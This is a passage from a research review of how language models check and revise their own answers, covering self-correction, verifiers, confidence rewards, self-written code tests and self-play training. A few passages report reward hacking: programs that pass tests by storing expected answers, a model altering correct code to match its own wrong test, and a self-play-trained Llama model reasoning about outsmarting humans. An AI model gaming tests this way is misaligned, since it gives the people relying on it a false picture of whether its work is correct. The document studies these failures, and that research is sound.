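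When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep their answers, all four models tested were less accurate after two rounds of revision than at the start. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. It changed its answers far more often on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there seem relevant enough that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. The wording of that request made a large difference. On GSM8K, one round of revision lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another, and no prompt they tried improved accuracy.

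They also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Most of the original gain on this task had come from telling the model to include every concept.

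Revision also takes several model calls, which a developer could instead use to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of a model read one another's answers and then revise their own. A single answer from GPT-3.5 was right on 76.7% of GSM8K problems.

| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
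|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate appears useful when compared with a single answer, but it used six or nine responses to do about as well as a vote among three. A test of whether revision helps therefore needs a baseline that uses as many responses.

### Errors that a model can repair but not find

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, for example, PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words.

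People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the step with the mistake, or recognised that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions. PaLM 2 reached about 25% at best on its own solutions.

Checking every step separately made the models more likely to fault flawless solutions. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model will find fault with about 46% of flawless twelve-step solutions.

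The researchers tested repair by supplying the true location of the mistake. Their program kept the steps before the mistake and had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step until it differed from the original, up to eight times. The model then continued from there. The break-even column below uses the formula from the start of this section. Revision raises overall accuracy only if the accuracy of the first answers is below that value.

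| Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 100% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 5.2% |

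The program also rewrote solutions that reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and some of those answers became wrong. The set included only 45 right answers for most tasks, so the figures for how often this happened are rough. Rewriting from a random step also fixed many wrong answers, so part of the improvement came from trying again. But rewriting from the true location of the error fixed roughly twice as many on most tasks, which is good evidence that PaLM 2 could fix more answers if it were better at finding errors.

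Simulations suggested that a model used to locate mistakes would need to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for revision to correct more answers than it spoiled on most tasks. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on labelled mistakes from the other four and tested it on the remaining one. It beat the larger model without this training on four of the five tasks, but its best accuracy was only 38%.

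When a model is poor at locating its errors, including its own guess at the location in the prompt can make it fix fewer of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors without a hint and 15.5% with its own guess in the prompt. For a Claude model, the share fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. The wrong guesses may have kept the models on their original line of reasoning.

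These experiments also show that the three steps do not always follow one another. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but fixed few of them. The Claude model detected only 10% but fixed almost three times as many as GPT-3.5, so it must have fixed some undetected errors by solving the problem again. DeepSeek, the most accurate model tested, fixed the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. Since 94% of its first answers were right, changing just 1.1% of those to wrong answers would have cancelled the gain from its corrections.

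### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, when the user asks for 1 + 1, the statement that the answer is 3 appears either in that message or at the start of the reply, which the model then continues. The wording is identical, so a model that corrects only the user's error evidently has the knowledge to correct both.

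The blind spot is defined as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%, because its success rate is 75% lower when the error is its own. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The test errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty solutions to harder mathematics problems.

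Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. With reasoning mode on and no added "Wait", its accuracy was 84.3%.

But Tsui had inserted these errors. When models saw mistakes they had made themselves, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot accounts for at least that share of their uncorrected errors. For the rest, the models may not have known the right answer, in which case presenting their work as someone else's would help little.

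Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of those examples were not mathematical, but the tests mostly were, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. It still was not especially accurate. On the hardest of the three test sets, its blind spot fell from 89% to 21%, but it recovered from only 23% of the errors in its own replies.

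The position of the error also changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two versions and subtracted it while a model was processing an error in its own reply. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then generally corrected errors more often, while random changes of the same size mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in a different way.

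*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) agrees that the role attached to the text matters, but treats it as the main cause and "Wait" as incidental. On this account, the model can check and revise its earlier reasoning, but fails to treat it as a separate object that it can call wrong. Relabelling the text as someone else's makes explicit criticism more likely.

A proposed mathematical explanation of the blind spot does not hold up. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) argues that the blind spot occurs when ρ, a measure of error growth, is at least 1, and that adding a word such as "Wait" removes it if the relative size of the word's effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is at least 1, this threshold is zero or negative, so any added word with any effect should remove the blind spot in exactly the cases where the theory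 predicts it.

### Teaching a verifier with the reference solution

Training on known final answers can teach a verifier to recognize that a solution is wrong, but not which step went wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by showing the model a reference solution during training. A model that cannot find a flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. Self-distillation then trains the model to give the same feedback without the reference solution.

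1. The generator, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, attempts a training problem.
2. A verifier reads the problem and the attempt, then writes a verdict and a critique.
3. The same model also acts as a teacher, with the reference solution added to its prompt.
4. Training moves the verifier's token probabilities towards the teacher's on the text the verifier has written. It also rewards verdicts that agree with the known answer.

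If x is the problem, y the attempt and y* the reference solution, the training loss is

L = D(V(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*)) + λ · L_verdict.

V is the verifier, V* is the teacher, D measures the difference between their output distributions, and λ sets the weight of the verdict reward.

The verifier is trained on its own text because it must continue from its own words at test time. Training it to copy the teacher's critiques did not help. Wu and Raghunathan think a verifier trained this way departs from the teacher's wording at test time and then has to continue from text unlike any it was trained on.

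After training, the verifier works without the reference solution. If it rejects an answer, the generator tries again using the critique, until the verifier accepts an answer or 20 rounds have passed.

One test problem begins with the numbers from 1 to 2020 and makes every later term the average of the previous 2020. The generator's solution was based on the false assumption that the sequence settles at the simple average of the starting numbers, and it gave 1010. The correct limit is (2 × 2020 + 1)/3 = 1347, because later starting numbers enter more of the averages and so carry more weight. The untrained verifier accepted 1010, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption.

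The largest gains came on science questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark. The hardest group contained questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every trial attempt, and the hard group contained questions it had solved less than 20% of the time.

| Set-up | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-verification | 2.1% | 11.4% |
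| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0% | 23.6% |

On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 20.6% accuracy with untrained self-verification and 27.4% with the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. The untrained verifier's scores rose each round, but accuracy did not improve. With a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy was 26.4%, so training mattered more than the difference in size.

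This method needs known answers during training but not afterwards. The teacher is given reference solutions, and the verdict reward depends on whether the verifier's decision matches the truth. Wu and Raghunathan avoid the human grading of critiques that DeepSeekMath-V2 had needed. The untrained verifier in the second row of the table is the purely self-generated version, and it achieved almost nothing.

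To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones. In the baseline, the generator received only the message that its solution appeared incorrect. Adding the untrained model's critiques raised accuracy on hard mathematics by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's critiques added another 3.2 points. A model's comments on its mistakes can therefore be useful even when it is poor at judging whether it has made any.

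The trained critiques were far from perfect. On a problem about a slow watch, the verifier correctly rejected the answer but flagged an elapsed time of 140 hours as an error, then recalculated it and got the same figure.

Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with independent attempts on the mathematics problems, allowing both the same number of solutions. The verifier picked one of the independent attempts that it accepted. Revision did better with the original generator, which suggests that the critiques helped the generator reach solutions it would rarely have found by trying again. Independent attempts did better with a generator already trained with reinforcement learning on first answers alone, apparently because that generator had never learned to use feedback.

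They therefore trained this generator further inside the revision loop, keeping the verifier frozen and rewarding correct final answers. Its first attempts improved too, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems, with no verifier at test time. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

Most of this improvement did not require the trained verifier. Averaged over both difficulty groups, the success rate of first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator practised with its own untrained critiques, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. The difference was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when the rates were 39.4% with untrained critiques and 43.3% with the trained verifier. The version with untrained critiques used no reference solutions, but its reward still depended on known answers. This result shows that practising with self-critique can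 help a model when its reward is based on an external check.

### Whether reasoning models correct themselves

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and others on text that such models have written. Both kinds often write "Wait" and reconsider without being prompted to. In Tsui's tests, they had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 90.8% of the errors inserted in its replies, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

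In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, revised their own answers on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate model marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection and checked whether later answers differed.

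More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. But this method misses any error that a model corrects before its first answer, which may be where most of the useful correction happens.

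Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning examples cut off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth statement of the answer, with the same total amount of text in each set. Accuracy was about four points higher with the longest examples than with the shortest. Almost all of the difference came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections. Every example already had the right answer where it was cut, so the additional reflections mostly confirmed that answer and gave the models little practice in overturning wrong ones.

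Pressing a model to reconsider does not reliably help either. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that most models, including those trained by reinforcement learning, fixed fewer than 5% of their wrong answers when forced to reflect. *FoE* (2026) studied reasoning models that write more solutions after their first. When the researchers inserted a warning about an error in one of these later solutions, the models appeared to correct it without doing so in 64.2% of cases and refused to correct it in 31.1%. The pattern was nearly reversed for first solutions, where real corrections were common.

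Tsui's results probably differ from these because of whose errors the models faced. A model can often spot an inserted error by rereading it, because the error conflicts with what the model would have written, but an answer it reached by its own reasoning creates no such conflict. Reinforcement learning appears to have taught models to recover from mistakes partway through their reasoning, but much less to overturn a conclusion.

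Training aimed directly at reflection can improve it. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) has a model write critiques of its own solutions, fine-tunes it on the good ones, and then rewards effective corrections through reinforcement learning. This improved accuracy and the quality of corrections, though models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the fine-tuning. The method uses known answers to decide which critiques to keep.

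## Code: running the program or trusting the model's confidence

Running a program gives a result that does not depend on the model's judgement, which makes code seem ideal for self-improvement. But the result shows only what the program does, not whether that is what the task required. To find that out, a developer must compare the result with something else, such as trusted tests, tests the model wrote, or the results of the model's other attempts. A developer can also reward the model for being confident, without running the program.

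### Confidence rewards

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 competitive programming problems. The rewards they tried were self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and probability disparity, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position. They measured single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

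| Reward | Peak accuracy (step) | Accuracy at the end (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (30) | 13.9% (160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (50) | 9.3% (200) |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (50) | 13.9% (170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (40) | 13.3% (150) |

Ground-truth training, which uses rewards from trusted tests, reached 15.4% accuracy at step 100. Token entropy briefly did better by 1.2 points, but that is only about three of the 279 problems. A developer would also need tests to know when accuracy had peaked.

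With all four confidence rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Ground-truth training kept responses at about 5,300 tokens. Jin and colleagues conclude that short responses earn higher confidence scores however hard the problem is.

That is only part of the explanation, because responses later became very long. By steps 150 to 170, responses under three of the four rewards had reached about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, and the model predicted every token with near certainty. Predictable text can be very short or very long, as He and colleagues found on mathematics.

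The researchers also tested whether confidence still distinguished right programs from wrong ones at step 105. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right program has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, minus the chance that it has lower confidence. If the right program has higher confidence 75% of the time and lower confidence 25% of the time, the correlation is 0.5.

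On all four measures of confidence, the correlation between confidence and correctness was weaker after training on self-certainty than after ground-truth training. It was also weaker after training on the other confidence rewards. This training raised confidence in both right and wrong programs, so the reward became less informative. However, the researchers compared trained models only with one another, so part of the difference may be due to ground-truth training making confidence more informative.

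The contrast was sharper with three passes over each batch of responses instead of one. Training on token entropy ended at 8.3%, while ground-truth training, with a changed clipping limit, rose to 17.7%.

Confidence rewards might still replace some tests early in training. A model that switched from self-certainty to trusted tests at step 50 reached 15.1%, almost the same as a model trained with tests from the start. Switching from self-certainty at step 105 gave only 12.0%, though a model that switched from token entropy at that step recovered to 14.8%.

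The results also depended on the model. The table below shows accuracy on the same LiveCodeBench problems, with longer responses allowed for the 1.5-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Trusted tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | not tested |

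For the smallest model, random rewards did slightly better than any confidence reward. Confidence rewards generally failed, but Qwen3-4B was an exception. On that model, self-certainty beat trusted tests by seven points and kept its lead until training ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, however, both scored about 26%.

Jin and colleagues attribute this exception to the model's greater capacity, but the larger 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit in the same way. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the confidence signal, because there was no random-reward run on Qwen3-4B.

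### Voting on what programs do

Two correct programs may share almost no lines, so a majority vote can't be taken by comparing their text. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One program sorts the list and returns the last number. Another goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. A third does the same but mistakenly starts with 0 as the largest number.

Running all three programs on the same inputs makes voting possible again. For the list 3, 9, 4, they all return 9. For the list −5, −2, the first two return −2 and the third returns 0, so the majority is right. But the vote would be wrong if most of the model's programs started from 0, and it would not reveal the mistake if every test list contained a positive number.

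Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, sampled 64 programs per problem and chose the one whose outputs most often matched those of the others. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 30.8% for a single attempt to 41.2%. For 48.9% of the problems, at least one of the 64 programs was correct. The researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, without using the expected outputs, so voting may work less well when a developer has no good inputs.

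When the agreed outputs were then used as a training reward, single-attempt accuracy rose to 36.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell to 45.0%. Voting accuracy after training was 40.5%, no better than before. On problems left out of training, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, a change within the margin of error.

Training therefore gave single attempts some of the benefit of voting, but they did not beat the original model's vote, as trained models had on mathematics. Launer and colleagues suggest that this is because wrong programs agree with one another too often. Programs that share a bug all receive a reward, whereas scattered wrong answers do not.

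In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model write the inputs as well. They ran 16 programs per problem on ten of these inputs and any examples in the problem statement. A program's score was the share of inputs on which it gave the most common output.

Low scores predicted failure well, but many programs with high scores also failed. Among Qwen3-4B's programs that scored 0.5 or less, 92% failed the hidden tests. Among programs that agreed with the majority on every input, 44% of Qwen3-4B's and 52% of Qwen3-8B's still failed.

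The researchers therefore designed a method that never rewards agreement. It leaves the higher-scoring half of each group of programs alone and makes the lower half less likely. It also penalises the model if its choice of tokens becomes too random. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | One attempt right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
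| Rewarding agreement directly | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalising scores below 0.5, without the limit on randomness | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| Penalising the lower half, with the limit on randomness | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary training with trusted public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |

The model's average score on three benchmarks it had not trained on also rose, from 13.8% to 25.4%. This is strong evidence that self-generated feedback can work for code if training relies on what the feedback measures well. The result does not show that agreement is a better signal than trusted tests, because the run with public tests used a different training method.

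### Tests the model writes itself

A test needs an input and an expected output, and a model writing its own tests has to work out the expected output itself. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get that output wrong. They had four models write ten tests for each of the 164 short Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark.

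GPT-4o gave the right expected output in 90% of its tests, but only 59% of its sets of ten tests had no mistakes. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the figures were 85% and 45%. Writing more tests added harder cases and more mistakes. With 20 tests per task, only 48% of GPT-4o's sets had no mistakes.

A single wrong test is enough to get a correct program rejected. In one case, the task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but one of the tests it wrote gave 1 as the expected output instead of 4.

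The list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 shows how such a mistake can happen. Counting positions from 0, each number from position 1 to position 4 is smaller than the one before it. The last such position is 4, but a model that looks for the first one will give 1 as the expected answer. When its program failed the test, GPT-4o changed the program to match the mistake.

False alarms like this must have been common. Under a stricter version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, GPT-4o's first programs were correct on 144 tasks and wrong on 20. About 67 of the test sets it wrote contained a mistake. Even if all 20 wrong programs were checked with flawed test sets, at least 47 correct programs were too. The self-written tests therefore rejected more than twice as many correct programs as wrong ones.

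The next table shows the effect of two rounds of revision, measured on the stricter version. In the columns for trusted and self-written tests, the models received the details of any failed test. In the last column, they received a record of how the program's variables changed as it ran on inputs the models had written, but no expected outputs.

| Model | First program | Trusted tests | Self-written tests | Variables only |
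|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Revising with trusted tests has the same advantage as revising with a known answer, since the model never changes a program that passes. Using self-written tests made every model perform worse. Performance fell less when the models learned only that a test had failed, probably because they did not see the wrong expected output. Letting the models see the variables' values as the program ran avoided most of the harm but improved results little.

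Self-written tests should do less harm on harder problems, where more of the rejected programs are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds in which it learned only whether its program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8%, and the other two models got slightly worse.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones using the same amount of compute, on models of that period, including GPT-4. Repair often helped only a little and sometimes not at all, though it helped more when a stronger model wrote the feedback.

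Using self-written tests to choose among finished programs avoids harmful revisions but improves accuracy only a little. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose among 32 programs using 32 of its own tests. Accuracy rose from 26.0% to 29.1%, while choosing a correct program whenever there was one would have raised it to 35.9%.

Wrong tests could do lasting damage in training. A wrong test gives every correct program a reward of 0. If some programs share the test's mistake and pass, training will make that mistake more common, and the model may then repeat it in later tests.

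### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on problems it writes itself, without asking it for the expected outputs. The model writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter computes the output.

1. The model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. The initial example was a program that returns its input unchanged.
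2. Python runs the program twice. The training code discards it if it fails, uses a forbidden package, or gives two different outputs.
3. The training code hides the output, the input or the program, and the same model has to work out the hidden part.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. Training updates the model on both writing problems and solving them.

Suppose the model writes a program that reverses a list and then drops the first number, and picks 1, 2, 3 as the input. Python returns 2, 1. If the training code hides the input and the model has to supply one, it could answer 1, 2, 9, because that also gives 2, 1. Any input counts as correct if running the program on it produces the right output.

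When the program is hidden, the model sees a short description and half of the examples, and the program it writes must also work on the other half. This discourages it from writing a program that just lists the outputs it has seen.

A right solution earns a reward of 1. If the model solves a share s of its attempts at a problem, the reward for writing that problem is

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

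A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time therefore earns a reward of 0.75, while an impossible or trivial one earns nothing. As the model improves, it has to write harder problems to earn the same reward.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% |
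| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained without any outside problems, averaged 50.4% across the two subjects. The best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people averaged 48.6%.

The large gains in mathematics may partly reflect ability that the Qwen models already had. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0% on the same mathematics tests, and even random rewards can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores. Llama's gains of about three points in each subject are probably a more reliable measure of what the method adds, although Llama was also weaker to begin with.

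Learning to write better problems contributed only a small part of the improvement. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method, and to 45.4% with training only on solving problems.

### Later work on self-written problems

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined whether Absolute Zero teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, which is called sharpening. The trained models did better than the original models with a few attempts per problem, but worse with many. The difference at many attempts was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the models lost any solutions in training. The results suggest that much of the gain came from sharpening, even though Python had checked every answer.

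Chae and colleagues also found that the problems became harder during training, as intended. But final accuracy fell by two points when they changed the reward to favour problems that the model solved half the time.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks with many steps, such as games and software tool use. The model writes a complete environment in code, including the rules, rewards and checks, and then learns to act in it. This brings back the danger of self-written tests, because the model's own code defines success.

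To limit this danger, the model also writes a hint for each environment. The reward for designing an environment is the difference between the model's results with and without the hint. A trivial or impossible task earns no reward because the hint makes no difference. But an environment with a faulty check could still earn a reward if the hint revealed how to pass the check.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best fixed-environment method by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks. Because the model based its environments on documents from a large collection of text, the feedback was not entirely self-generated. The researchers found that using these documents was critical to success.

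### What execution cannot check

Absolute Zero avoids wrong expected outputs by using only tasks about what a given program does. Most programming tasks instead require a program that does what a person wants, and the tests for this are usually incomplete.

On MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, 91.5% of GPT-4o's first programs passed the original tests, but only 76.5% passed an extended set with 35 times as many tests. About one in six of the programs that passed the original tests were therefore wrong, and a training loop that used those tests would have rewarded them.

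Training can also teach a model to satisfy the tests without doing the task. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only the lists [], [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 2, 1]. A program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers will pass every test but cannot sort any other list. Hiding some of the tests makes this harder, but only if the model cannot predict what they contain.

Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't check the reasoning behind it. A Llama model trained with Absolute Zero sometimes wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward depended on the final answer and its format, so it didn't discourage such passages.

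The strictest external check is formal verification, in which a proof checker confirms that a program meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One model writes new specifications, and a 3-billion-parameter model learns from the programs and proofs that Verus accepts. On 78 problems left out of training, the second model solved 25.3% at the first attempt, compared with 11.0% after training only on the original specifications. Verus can fail to verify a correct program, so the researchers did not penalise the model for rejected ones. Verus never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but the specification may be incomplete. If it requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

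## Answering questions about images and checking the answers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *ViPER* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely copied LLaVA design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A connector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question.

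It then chooses each token of its answer from

p(next token | image, question, answer so far).

Only the first of these three inputs comes from the picture. The language model has also learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow others. If the question alone makes one answer very likely, the model can give that answer whatever the picture shows.

Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, give an example in which the prompt mentions that a seed grows into a tree, but the correct answer based on the picture is "leaf". Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given the picture every time, but it answered "seed" five times and "leaf" three times, so a majority vote would choose "seed".

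A verifier can ignore the picture in the same way, which researchers test by withholding it.

### Choosing among several answers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Aha Moment Revisited* on 754 geometry questions from the GeoQA dataset. Each model answered every question four times. The researchers then either took a majority vote or asked the model to pick the best of its four answers, with or without seeing the diagram. All the models except Qwen2-VL-2B had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning.

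| Model | Single answer | Verified with image | Verified without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

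Voting scored higher than verification with the image for four of the six models. For Qwen2-VL-2B and R1-VL-7B, verification was ahead by 0.3 and 0.4 points, a difference of only two or three questions. With eight answers per question, voting did better for all five reasoning models. It also did better in every comparison on MathVista, a set of 1,000 questions about diagrams, charts and photographs.

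Withholding the diagram helped both VLAA-Thinker models, but the other four did slightly better with it. The five reasoning models provide 20 comparisons across both datasets and both numbers of answers. Verification was more accurate without the image in ten, more accurate with it in nine, and tied in one. These results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models make poor use of the image when checking answers, but not their stronger claim that verifiers do better without it. On MathVista, for example, VLAA-Thinker-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 58.2% when the researchers withheld the image from the verifier.

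VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 27.5% when choosing among the four answers, which is much worse than chance. Picking one at random should be about as accurate as giving a single answer, which scored 44.2%. The researchers found that the VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing an answer, so some of the loss probably came from failing to follow the instructions rather than from ignoring the diagram.

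The prompt may also have made checking harder because it required the model to name its choice before giving its reasons. Song and colleagues found that text models judged more reliably when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

Voting also beat self-verification on text questions in the Weaver experiment, so its advantage is not specific to images. The evidence about perceptual grounding comes from the comparison with and without the image.

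Wu and colleagues also looked for "aha moments", passages where a model checks its work or backtracks. Answers containing them were not consistently more accurate. When the chosen answer was wrong, another sample was correct and contained an aha moment 2.7% of the time for R1-VL-2B and 19.5% of the time for VL-Rethinker-7B.

### When a change of format looks like better selection

One way to favour answers that depend on the picture is to alter the picture slightly and check which answers the model still gives. Zheng and Kurban tested such a method. The model first writes eight answers with reasoning. It then gives four short answers, without reasoning, for each of six altered copies of the picture. The alterations, which include cropping, masking the background and changing the brightness, should not change the correct answer.

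Each candidate's score is its number of votes among the eight reasoned answers, plus twice the sum of its shares of the short answers on the six altered copies. Suppose "seed" has five votes and "leaf" has three, but on each altered copy "leaf" gets 75% of the short answers and "seed" gets 25%. Then "leaf" scores 3 + 2 × 6 × 0.75 = 12 and "seed" scores 5 + 2 × 6 × 0.25 = 8, so the method selects "leaf".

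Accuracy on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photographs, was 31.8 points higher with the method than with a majority vote. But the method had also added 24 short answers to a vote that previously contained only long ones, so Zheng and Kurban ran a control with the same number of short answers, all based on the original picture. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Vote among reasoned answers | With short answers on altered pictures | With short answers on the original picture |
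|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| ViLP | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

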